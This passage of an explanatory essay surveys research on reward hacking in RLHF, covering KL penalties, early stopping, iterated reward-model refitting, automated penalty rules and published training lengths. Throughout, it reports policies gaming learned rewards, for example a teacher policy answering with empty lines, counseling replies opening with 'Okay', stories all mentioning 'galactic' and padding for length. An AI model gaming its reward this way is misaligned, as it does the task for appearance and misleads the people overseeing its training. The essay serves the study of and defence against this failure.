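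Whether a penalty of 2.5 is large depends on the scale of the reward. If scores ran from 0 to 1, it would outweigh any possible gain. In Corbitt's run, the Google headline raised the average predicted score by about 177 points. If that exploit had also required a KL divergence of 50 nats, a coefficient of 0.05 would have subtracted only 2.5 points. He would have needed a coefficient above 3.5 to cancel the gain, and that would probably have stopped the policy from learning anything else.

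Coefficients from different teams are also hard to compare because some algorithms average the divergence over an answer's tokens instead of adding it up. If the nonsense string is 25 tokens long, its 50 nats become 2 nats per token, and a coefficient of 0.05 lowers the reward by 0.1 instead of 2.5.

The KL divergence also doesn't show how the policy would find the string. At a probability of $e^{-50}$, the policy will practically never write it by chance. It has to get there through other answers, each probable enough under the current policy to be sampled and with a high enough score for the update to reinforce it. Repetition makes this easier. Once an answer contains "the the the", the reference model itself gives a high probability to another "the", so the first few repetitions account for most of the KL divergence.

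### A teacher that learned to say nothing

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in an experiment with small KL budgets. The policy played a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and was also the reference model for the teacher. A small classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the teacher received that score as its reward. The chat ended at 256 tokens.

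They first tried an ordinary KL penalty with a fixed coefficient but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised the coefficient enough to prevent this, the policy never started learning. So they designed the policy so that it could not exceed a set amount of KL over the whole chat. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the policy had learned too little.

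The policies learned to write empty lines. An empty line from the teacher tended to get an empty line from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty lines use few tokens, so many of them fit into one chat, and each added another 0.5 to the reward. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more of them. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing, and the policy produced empty lines only part of the time, though nearly all of its budget still went toward producing them.

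Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. After several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the policy could keep producing them with almost no further divergence. Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare the transcripts, and it chose the untrained model over the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and over the 20-nat policy 89% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model trained by imitation can't rule out that people would do a certain thing, especially in a new situation, so it gives some probability to simple behavior that no person would show. They doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, the probability that corresponds to 10 nats. But Mixtral gave this enough probability for the policy to get most of the way to this behavior within a KL budget of 10 nats.

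For an idealized predictor, they prove that a policy can switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking after an event the predictor has never seen. The KL divergence this requires has an upper bound that depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and doesn't grow with how long the policy then continues. The proof doesn't apply directly to Mixtral, and they note that the experiment supports only part of the theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

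They advise measuring the KL of the whole episode instead of the average per token. When they lengthened the chats and kept the total KL budget the same, the average per token fell, but the teacher was silent just as often with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. A team that tracked only the average would have thought the longer chats were safer.

This experiment shows that a small KL budget doesn't guarantee good behavior. The result counts less against early stopping, since anyone who read a transcript would have seen what was wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about how soon a good reward model is gamed, because the reward came from a ready-made sentiment classifier that nobody had trained to judge teachers, and rewarding each reply favors short replies.

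### Helpfulness and the figure of 0.3 nats per token

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* that general helpfulness dropped in all of their models at a KL divergence of around 0.3 nats per token from the model before fine-tuning. They had used reinforcement learning to train models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K's maths problems with a range of learning rates and other settings. In a further test of 48 fine-tuning settings on one model, most settings stayed between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness collapsed above 0.3.

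The 0.3 figure is a poor KL budget for RLHF because the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies worked solutions and there is no reward model to game. The models lost their earlier helpfulness because they were training on something else. The safety score also fell as the divergence grew, well before 0.3, so even for fine-tuning the figure is a point of breakdown rather than a safe limit. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues' 10 nats average about 0.04 per token over a full transcript, and a teacher with that budget was already clearly worse than an untrained one.

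The result does support watching KL as a sign of forgetting. Lambert cites another 2026 study, by Shenfeld and colleagues, in which KL divergence measured on the new task almost exactly predicted how much a model had forgotten of its earlier tasks. But a policy can game its reward model without forgetting, for example by learning to flatter users while staying just as good at maths, and a KL curve won't show which of the two is happening.

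A larger divergence can even be useful. Sabbaghi and colleagues propose a training method that prepares a model for later fine-tuning by giving more weight to its low-scoring answers. With a weaker KL penalty, this method produced policies that kept more of their reward after fine-tuning.

### Runs that end for other reasons

Runs are often short because the policy has stopped improving, so a short run isn't by itself evidence of gaming. In the introduction to the RLHF Book, the online edition of his textbook, Lambert describes the final model as the one a team has when "performance has saturated," and doesn't mention a collapse.

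Singhal and colleagues usually trained for 150 to 200 steps with 64 answers per step, so a 200-step run used 12,800 answers. Runs of up to 400 steps generally improved neither the reward model's score nor the judges' preferences. A 200-step run took about 16 hours on two graphics processors, so a 400-step run would have taken more than a day. In a typical run, the KL divergence fell during the second half, because the policy had already collected most of the available reward and the penalty was pulling it back toward the reference model. If the policy had just found an exploit and was moving toward it, one would expect the KL divergence to rise.

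These runs still involved gaming. On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain in score came from longer answers, and training on length alone did almost as well with the judges. So a policy can exploit a reward model's preference for length from early in a run without any jump or collapse. Someone who knew only that the run lasted 200 steps couldn't tell whether this had happened or the run had ended because the policy had learned all it could.

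Kutalev and Markoff describe a different cause of decline, in the training algorithm. To keep PPO stable, they rescaled the advantages in every batch to have the same spread. Answers that score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 then produce the same advantages as answers that score 2, 1, 1 and 0. Early in the run, the differences between answers carry real information. Once the score stops growing, they are mostly noise, but the updates stay as large as before and push the policy in random directions. The model gradually gets worse, even if the reward model has no exploitable errors.

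This looks much like overoptimization, since a run that was going well begins to produce a worse model. But the reward model's score has levelled off, whereas in gaming it usually keeps climbing. Kutalev and Markoff recommend stopping at that point or lowering the learning rate. A lower learning rate makes the random updates smaller, but it doesn't correct a reward model that overrates certain answers, so in that case a team has to change the reward.

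## The view that longer runs are possible with new data and added penalties

Early stopping and KL budgets restrain the policy without changing the reward model. Other researchers change the reward during training. They think runs are short because the reward model stays fixed while the policy moves away from the answers labelers compared, so a team that keeps updating the reward should be able to keep training.

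In a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL, John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder and the inventor of PPO, described collecting new comparisons between rounds of reinforcement learning as the normal way of working. A team fits a reward model to comparisons and does "a little RL" against it. By then the policy has exploited some of the reward model's flaws, and the scores may no longer be accurate for the policy's new answers. The team collects comparisons of those answers, refits the reward model, and does another round of reinforcement learning.

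Schulman doesn't say how many steps "a little" is. He agrees with Karpathy that the policy will eventually find adversarial examples, and he considers these worse than ordinary unfamiliar inputs because training pushes the policy toward the reward model's errors. But he treats the end of a run as the time to collect new data.

Refitting the reward model only corrects errors that labelers recognize. If the reward model gives "dhdhdhdh" the maximum score, labelers will reject it every time, and the next reward model will score it low. Padding is harder to fix because, if labelers like padded answers too, their new comparisons will reinforce the error. Schulman says he worries less about noise in the labels than about consistent biases, and gives the example that people often prefer longer answers unless they are instructed to reward brevity.

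### Four rounds of refitting

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the cycle under controlled conditions. They took instructions from the public dataset AlpacaFarm and replaced human labelers with a reward model of 7 billion parameters. This "gold" model also served as the measure of true quality. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it was trained against had 70 or 160 million.

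In each round, the policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on these labels. They then ran PPO for 6,000 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, so a drift of 200 nats lowered the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. They did four rounds, with eight random seeds in most settings.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had diverged about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. The gap between the learned reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but the gains were small after the third, and some overoptimization remained in every version of the method.

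Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the newest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, also improved on a single round, but by less.

The results depended heavily on which policy each new round started from. A longer run in the literal sense would continue from the existing policy. When Wolf and colleagues did this, using a sample of the earlier comparisons, the policy did not recover from the damage of the early rounds, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this to falling entropy, as the policy's answers had become too similar to give reinforcement learning much variation to learn from.

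A compromise was to start each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final policies. This helped on average but didn't fix the most damaged policies. The safest choice was to restart from the original model every round.

Restarting the policy in every round qualifies the claim that refitting allows longer runs, because the final policy has had 6,000 steps of training, the same as the first. The earlier 18,000 steps trained policies that were discarded after producing answers for the gold model to compare. Refitting improved the reward model, which made a run of the same length safer.

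Wolf and colleagues also ask whether the cycle ever settles. They call a reward model stable if a team could optimize a policy against it, collect comparisons of the results, retrain, and get the same reward model back. A theory of repeated retraining called performative prediction guarantees fast convergence to such a model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in what the policy writes. They point out that PPO generally breaks this condition because a small change in the reward can lead to a very different policy. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that exploits eventually run out, though it doesn't rule that out either.

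Retraining the reward model can also take several rounds to have any visible effect. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined preference data in which some pairs showed a bias only in the preferred answer. Reinforcement learning quickly spread the bias to nearly all of the policy's answers. In each later round, the researchers sampled four answers from the best model so far for each of 2,560 new prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them, added the rankings to the old data, and retrained the reward model. They then restarted reinforcement learning from the initial policy.

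The bias spread about as fast in rounds two and three as in round one. It spread more slowly in round four, and refitting largely suppressed it only in round five, with a trade-off against answer quality. One likely reason for the delay is that the old comparisons stayed in the dataset, so the new ones had to outweigh them. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping all the old data, but that may be the wrong choice when the old data is the source of the problem.

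### Writing penalties during the run

Refitting the reward model takes time and usually means restarting the policy's training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Dynalize, which keeps the reward model and subtracts penalties for its exploits as they appear. The researchers work mostly at Sword Health, a health technology company.

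Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers along with their scores. It looks for bad habits among the answers that training is reinforcing, and describes each as a rule that can be checked on a single answer. A rule needs evidence from at least two prompts, and each reading adds at most one. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the current rules, and the reward becomes

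$$r = r_{\mathrm{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of rules broken}).$$

Each broken rule subtracts 0.5 from an answer's score, so an answer that scores 2.0 but breaks three rules ends up with 0.5, below an answer that scores 1.2 and breaks none. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people are 62% likely to prefer an answer with a lead of 0.5, which one penalty cancels, and 73% likely to prefer one with a lead of 1.0, which two penalties cancel. Rules drop out once no answer breaks them. Training continues while the large model reads, so the method doesn't delay the run.

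This automates what Corbitt's team does by hand every 30 or 40 steps, and is the kind of automatic detection Mowshowitz said a team would need.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, for 200 steps of 512 answers each. One run trained it to write a counselor's next reply to a patient, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The other trained it to write short stories, using a reward model based on readers' preferences. To measure quality separately from the reward models, they used MindEval, which rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and a creative writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Language models grade both.

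| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, its score kept climbing while benchmark scores rose and then fell. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward model never scored the policy's reasoning, but habits appeared there too. The share of traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

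None of this is as absurd as "dhdhdhdh". "Okay" is a normal way to begin a reply, and someone reading a single conversation might not notice anything wrong. In one example, a patient says that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone recaps the patient's week at length, brings up a family brunch, and offers a choice of three exercises. The policy trained with penalties asks what happened when the irritation took over.

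Late in the run, the policy's replies became more formulaic but only slightly less clinically accurate. Half of the decline in MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. The score on that criterion fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to an average of 2.52 late in the run, while clinical accuracy fell from 3.66 to 3.54.

The penalties curbed the habits they targeted. "Okay" spread as fast in the run with penalties as in the run without them until step 47, when a rule against conversational filler was added, with "Okay, so" among its examples. By the end of training, replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone broke more than four of the twenty counseling rules on average, while replies from the policy trained with penalties broke fewer than two.

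In counseling, the best checkpoint of the ordinary run scored 3.69, and the longer run with penalties scored 0.11 higher at step 200. For stories, the gain over early stopping was 1.6 points. These gains are modest, though choosing the highest of many noisy checkpoints slightly inflates the early-stopped model's score. The runs with penalties also ended below their own best checkpoints, so the method may slow the decline rather than prevent it. A run of 200 steps is still short compared with runs that use verifiable rewards.

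The evaluation is partly circular because GLM 5.2 both wrote the rules and graded the benchmarks. When Baldo and colleagues had two other language models grade the same counseling conversations, the advantage of the penalties late in the run was 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 under GLM 5.2. This rules out a quirk of GLM 5.2 as the explanation, but not a preference that language models share. The instructions for finding exploits mention formulaic openers and templated structure, which also lower scores on MindEval's naturalness criterion. The psychologists' preferences, at least as the reward model learned them, had favored that formulaic style, and no psychologist compared the final policies. There is much less room for doubt when almost all the stories are "galactic".

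The method also depends on an LLM judge, the kind of grader that Karpathy expects a policy to game within tens of steps. But this judge can only take points away. If the policy fools it completely, the reward is just the reward model's score, as it would be without a judge. A policy can gain far more by fooling an LLM judge that can award full marks. The bigger weakness is that Dynalize can't penalize a habit until it has appeared in several answers, as Baldo and colleagues acknowledge.

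They also trained the policy on conversations with a simulated patient, in which it wrote up to four replies. The reward model received the earlier replies as input, so it could have penalized repetition, such as a fourth "Okay". The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward model's score climbed.

### Retraining on the known exploits

The counseling run produced a list of exploits and thousands of answers that displayed them. Baldo and colleagues used these to test whether a reward model trained on examples of the exploits would be harder to game. They paired answers that broke no rules with answers to the same prompt that broke at least one, and labeled the rule-abiding answer as preferred. They added these roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so, trained a new reward model on the combined set, and then trained a policy against it.

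The policy still gamed the new reward model. MindEval scores rose and then fell again while the new reward model's score kept rising. Ordinary testing did not reveal the problem with either reward model, since the old one predicted 78.48% of held-out preferences correctly and the new one 78.61%.

Baldo and colleagues' lists for the two runs overlap more than their description suggests. They say that the exploits in the new run were mostly different, which would fit Karpathy's doubt about patching them one at a time. But "Stacked multi-part questions" is a title in both lists, and at least five more of the fifteen new rules closely match old ones, such as those against restating the patient's words before asking a question and against offering a menu of possible answers. The retrained reward model therefore seems to have kept rewarding some of the habits it had been retrained to penalize.

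Other exploits were new. Many of the old rules were about padding, but a new one covers replies as short as "Night." and "Talk soon." The retrained reward model may have overcorrected by rewarding brevity too much.

However, the experiment is a weak test of Schulman's cycle because it involved only one refit and no new human comparisons. The preferred answers also had to score in the top quarter according to the original reward model, so any flaw that the rules had missed could enter the new data as a preferred trait. *Alignment Tampering* reported little benefit before its fourth round, so it would also have looked like a failure after one round. Baldo and colleagues do show that a team can't retrain once against a list of known exploits and expect the next run to be safe.

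### Moving the reference model

The KL penalty keeps a policy close to the reference model, which eventually stops the policy from improving. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference model with a copy of the current policy every 200 steps, without changing the reward model or collecting new data.

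On paper, these resets should only weaken the penalty. In the exact solution of the training objective, each period multiplies an answer's relative probability by the same factor, $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $k$ periods

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is also the ideal policy for a single run with a coefficient of $\beta/k$. Five periods at 0.3 should therefore lead to the same policy as one long run at 0.06.

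Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. By step 1,200, runs with and without resets scored similarly on the reward model used for training, but the run with resets scored clearly higher on the larger one. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty. Resets also helped two of the other three models they tried. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which won about 82% of the time either way.

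They attribute this to the shape of the reward. An exploit is often a narrow peak, where one odd format scores very highly and slight variations on it don't. In each period, the score rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues past that point, the policy drifts toward flatter regions, where small changes to its weights hardly change the score. The reward model was more accurate there. Its error on the policy's own answers fell late in each period, although the reward model had not changed.

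In runs of 1,500 steps, longer periods between resets generally gave better results, but periods of 400 steps took too much computing time to use throughout. The advice to train past the point where the score levels off may not conflict with Kutalev and Markoff's recommendation to stop there or lower the learning rate. They traced the decline to rescaling the advantages in every batch, and Ackermann and colleagues used an algorithm without that rescaling.

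The theory assumes continuous actions instead of words, and it covers only narrow peaks in the reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that a reward could also be wrong across a broad, flat region and that their approach might then lead the policy there, though they didn't see this happen. A reward model's bias toward longer responses may be an example, since adding or removing a sentence changes the score only slightly.

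They also sought flat regions directly by penalizing the size of the gradient, which measures how sharply the score responds to changes in the policy's weights. On AlpacaFarm, a 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time with this penalty and 52.8% with a KL penalty. However, in all three repetitions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the run with the gradient penalty reached its early-stopping point sooner than the run with the KL penalty.

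The gradient penalty made a larger difference against an LLM judge. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 37.5% of GSM8K's maths problems before training. After training without a penalty against a judge of the same size, it solved 1.9%, even though the judge was given the correct answers. It solved 55.5% when trained with a KL penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

### Developers' own accounts

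Few developers have published accounts of long runs against learned rewards. The most detailed is *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, which used models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. The team added five million new prompts to an existing one million, expecting useful training to last longer. Overall test scores peaked at around step 3,500 and then gradually declined, and the extra prompts brought no improvement.

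That is far beyond a few hundred steps, but the reward was harder to game than a plain reward model. Programs checked some answers, for example by running code. For the rest, a trained model compared the policy's answer with a reference answer. The reference was a correct solution on reasoning tasks, while on other tasks an ordinary reward model picked the best of several answers that the model had given before reinforcement learning.

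A score of 0.5 meant that the policy's answer was as good as the reference. The policy scored higher than that on about 90% of the new prompts, which would mean that it was beating the best available answers. But when Shen and colleagues read the outputs, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were gamed and worse than the references. Gaming was more common and more severe at higher scores.

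The paper is inconsistent about which abilities declined. One passage lists maths among those that rose and then fell, while another says that maths and coding scores improved steadily throughout. The second account fits the rewards better, since maths and coding tasks had correct answers to compare against.

To address this, they kept only the new prompts with scores in the lowest tenth, which left fewer opportunities for gaming, and trained first on code, then added maths, then everything else. They say the aim was to improve the model before gaming and the loss of variety became serious. They still picked the best checkpoint from the first 4,000 steps. So the team with the longest of these runs ended up close to Lambert's position, getting more out of the period before the decline instead of trying to extend it.

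Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of the chat models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025. For each, it gathered conversations with the previous version, had annotators compare replies, retrained its reward models, and trained a new chat model. Meta had developed successive versions of Llama 2 in a similar way.

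The team took precautions against gaming at several points. It filtered out comparisons whose two replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score replies by either. During reinforcement learning it used a reward model that scores one reply at a time, and when choosing a version to release it also used one that compares two replies. It kept each update small enough to avoid overfitting.

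Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased user engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Failures to follow a character's instructions fell from 26.6% of replies to 5.8%. This is good evidence that a team can keep improving a model against learned rewards for well over a year. It is weaker evidence about the length of any single run, because each version also went through supervised training and direct preference optimization, and the trials compared finished models. Engagement is also only a proxy for quality, and GPT-4o's flattering update did well with users in trials too.

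Refitting the reward model may not make longer runs possible, even where it reduces gaming. Shen and colleagues accept that it can reduce gaming, but they found that the policy's answers became steadily less varied during training, which they regard as a critical obstacle to longer runs. Wolf and colleagues had the same problem when they continued training a policy from an earlier run. Shen and colleagues also report that their RLHF models did only about as well as sampling five answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. That method produces a KL divergence of about 0.8 nats from the original model.

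## Whether training reports bear out the figure of a few hundred steps

Several developers have published how long they trained a policy against a reward model. Most of the figures are a few hundred, but the units differ. DeepSeek counts updates of the policy's weights, Meta counts sampling rounds, and OpenAI counts answers. The developers also stopped for different reasons, and of these three only DeepSeek says it stopped because of gaming.

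### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two stages of reinforcement learning, the second lasting 1,700 steps. For the first 1,300 steps, programs supplied the rewards, mostly by checking answers to problems in maths, coding and logic. DeepSeek added general prompts and learned preference rewards only for the last 400, because it had found that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking".

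DeepSeek had taken some care over the reward model for helpfulness. It had another of its models, V3, compare two answers to each prompt four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long ones. A second reward model, trained on 106,000 examples labeled safe or unsafe, scored safety.

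An appendix to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the policy gamed the helpfulness reward model. The policy's helpfulness score kept rising during training while its results on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, got worse. The paper plots both curves on an axis that extends to 700 steps, so DeepSeek seems to have let this run go well past 400. The Codeforces axis covers only 28% to 36% of problems solved, so the policy lost at most eight percentage points. That is far milder than the collapse into "dhdhdhdh" that Karpathy described, and someone reading a few chat replies would probably have missed it.

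Some of this decline may also have had causes other than gaming. Codeforces measures programming, while the reward model scored how helpful the answers were. A policy trained for hundreds of updates on general prompts might lose some programming skill even if its reward were perfect. DeepSeek blames biases in the reward model, which is plausible, but the appendix doesn't compare people's preferences for early and late answers, which would show whether the answers became less helpful as their helpfulness score rose.

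In the second stage, the released model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark graded by a language model. Its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. DeepSeek attributes the chat gains mainly to the general data and preference rewards. If that is right, 400 steps were enough for a large improvement, as Lambert would expect.

The Arena-Hard gain probably overstates the improvement. When V3 labeled the training pairs, DeepSeek gave it the prompt format that Arena-Hard uses for its own judge, so the reward model learned to predict the verdicts of a very similar test. Gains on such benchmarks can also be larger than gains in human ratings. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that a new set of training prompts raised results by 4% on Arena-Hard and 7% on AlpacaEval, but raised human graders' overall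 satisfaction by only 1.3% to 2.0%. Still, a week after its release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, in a ranking that corrects for style.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a sister model, for 10,400 steps in about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. At that pace, 400 steps take less than eight hours, so computing cost doesn't explain why DeepSeek stopped there. In its paper's conclusion, DeepSeek lists reward hacking among the unsolved problems and says that, for tasks without a reliable reward, it relied on supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only "hundreds of steps". It calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

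### The 10,400 steps of R1-Zero

DeepSeek used only programmed rewards, for correct answers and proper formatting, to train R1-Zero for 26 times as many steps as R1's preference phase. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek chose not to use learned rewards for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies game them in large-scale training. Schulman describes retraining the reward model as the normal remedy, but DeepSeek says this takes substantial computing power and complicates the whole process. It decided that retraining wasn't worth the trouble when a program could check the answers.

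The contrast between 400 and 10,400 steps is the best published support for Karpathy's claim that verifiable rewards withstand much more optimization than learned reward models. Both figures come from DeepSeek, which used the same algorithm and very similar settings in each case. But the comparison isn't controlled. R1-Zero started from a model with no training in following instructions, so it had far more to learn than R1 did by its last 400 steps. Some of R1-Zero's late progress also came from a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer and performance jumped.

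The long run also had side effects. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, since neither reward measured readability. It scored only 24.7 on AlpacaEval. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model. Training on a verifiable reward can therefore make a policy worse in ways the reward doesn't measure. The correctness of R1-Zero's answers, which its reward did measure, kept improving on problems outside the training set.

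### Earlier runs at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models for 256,000 episodes, where an episode is one answer to one prompt. Each sampling round produced 512 answers, so training took 500 rounds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that OpenAI chose this length because training the 1.3-billion-parameter model for longer didn't help. When OpenAI doubled the length to 512,000 episodes, that model fell slightly below the original GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD.

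That suggests the run had levelled off and was beginning to weaken the model's other skills, more than that the policy had found an exploit. But the KL penalty was limiting how far the policy could move. Human ratings were poor when OpenAI removed the penalty or set its coefficient to 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. So 500 rounds may have been a safe length only because OpenAI used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.02.

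OpenAI left open whether more prompts or larger models would make longer training worthwhile. InstructGPT had about 31,000 distinct prompts, so the policy answered each one about eight times. In a later ByteDance experiment, five million extra prompts brought no improvement, which suggests that more prompts alone aren't enough.

Meta's figure looks closest to Karpathy's. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports training every model with PPO for 200 to 400 iterations, with early stopping. Each iteration was one sampling round of 512 answers. On the 70-billion-parameter model, an iteration took about five and a half minutes, so 400 took about a day and a half.

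Meta built five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. Until the fourth version, the team used only rejection sampling, in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt and then trains on the one the reward model scores highest. After that, it added PPO, starting from a model already trained with rejection sampling. The 200 to 400 PPO iterations therefore leave out most of the policy's optimization against Llama 2's reward models. The team also collected new comparisons every week, because it found that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly when the policy's answers change.

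Touvron and colleagues checked for gaming by also scoring the policy with a second, more general reward model trained on public preference data, and saw no divergence between the two models' scores. They suggest that the regular updates may have helped. The check could miss errors that the models shared, because the main reward models had also trained partly on public preference data. Even so, Meta's record can't count as a case of a reward model that broke after 400 rounds, because Meta stopped there without reporting a problem.

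A smaller run from the same year shows that total length can be misleading. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) presents a framework for studying RLHF with simulated labelers, but it also reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on real human preferences. PPO ran for 390 sampling rounds of 512 answers, very close to Meta's upper figure, yet performance "typically peaked very early on during training". The run's length alone would suggest that the reward model had lasted for about 400 rounds, but most of those rounds came after the best checkpoint.

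### Converting steps into answers and sampling rounds

In DeepSeek's paper, a step is a single update of the policy. Each step uses 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. But the policy doesn't write new answers for every step. It writes 8,192 at a time, and DeepSeek splits them into 16 batches and takes one step on each. For the 400 steps with preference rewards, this gives

$$400 \times 512 = 204{,}800 \text{ answers}, \qquad \frac{204{,}800}{8{,}192} = 25 \text{ sampling rounds.}$$

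This assumes that the second stage used the same batch sizes as the first. DeepSeek says only that it kept most of the settings.

Meta's longest runs also used 204,800 answers, in 400 rounds of 512. Meta split each round into eight batches and made one update on each, for a total of 3,200. The figure of 400 therefore counts updates at DeepSeek but rounds at Meta. With the same number of answers, Meta's policy had eight times as many updates as DeepSeek's and sixteen times as many rounds of fresh answers.

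The table adds two academic runs, one from *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) and one from the standard set-up of Singhal and colleagues.

| Run | Updates | Sampling rounds | Answers | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, preference phase | 400 | 25 | 204,800 | 0.001 |
| Llama 2 | 1,600–3,200 | 200–400 | 102,400–204,800 | 0.005 or 0.01 |
| InstructGPT | 4,000 | 500 | 256,000 | 0.02 |
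| *AlpacaFarm*, human preferences | 1,560 | 390 | 199,680 | 0.02 |
| *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | 10,000 | 156 | 80,000 | 0.05 |
| Singhal and colleagues | 200 or more | up to 200 | up to 12,800 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (programmed rewards) | 10,400 | 650 | 5.3 million | 0.001 |

The synthetic-feedback run made almost as many updates as R1-Zero, although R1-Zero's policy generated 67 times as many answers. The synthetic-feedback run made 64 updates per sampling round because it went through each round's 512 answers four times in batches of 32. Its update count alone would make it look like a striking exception to the claim that reward models break early, but it had fewer sampling rounds than any of Meta's runs.

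The R1-Zero row may be slightly off. Training for 10,400 steps at 32 questions per step comes to about 333,000 questions. DeepSeek says this was 1.6 passes over the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but the reasoning datasets it lists add up to about 80,000. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one listed.

The number of answers varies much less than the other counts. If we exclude Singhal and colleagues, every run in the table with a learned reward used between 80,000 and 256,000 answers, while the number of updates varies by a factor of 25. The 200-step run at Sword Health also falls in this range, with 102,400 answers, as does the point at which Anthropic's two reward models stopped agreeing, after about 150,000 samples. These figures might suggest that a reward model lasts for roughly 100,000 to 250,000 answers.

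I doubt the pattern means that much.

The teams didn't choose their settings independently. *AlpacaFarm* adapted code that OpenAI had published, Meta followed OpenAI's earlier summarization work, and most of these runs use a batch of 512 answers. Teams that start from the same settings will tend to do similar amounts of training, regardless of how much their reward models can withstand. Singhal and colleagues saw heavy gaming of length within 12,800 answers, while Ziegler and colleagues continued training to two million.

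### How much a step changes the policy

When a policy first writes an exploit depends on how many answers it has written, regardless of the size of the rounds. How fast the exploit then spreads depends more on the number of rounds, because an update can only reinforce answers the policy has already written.

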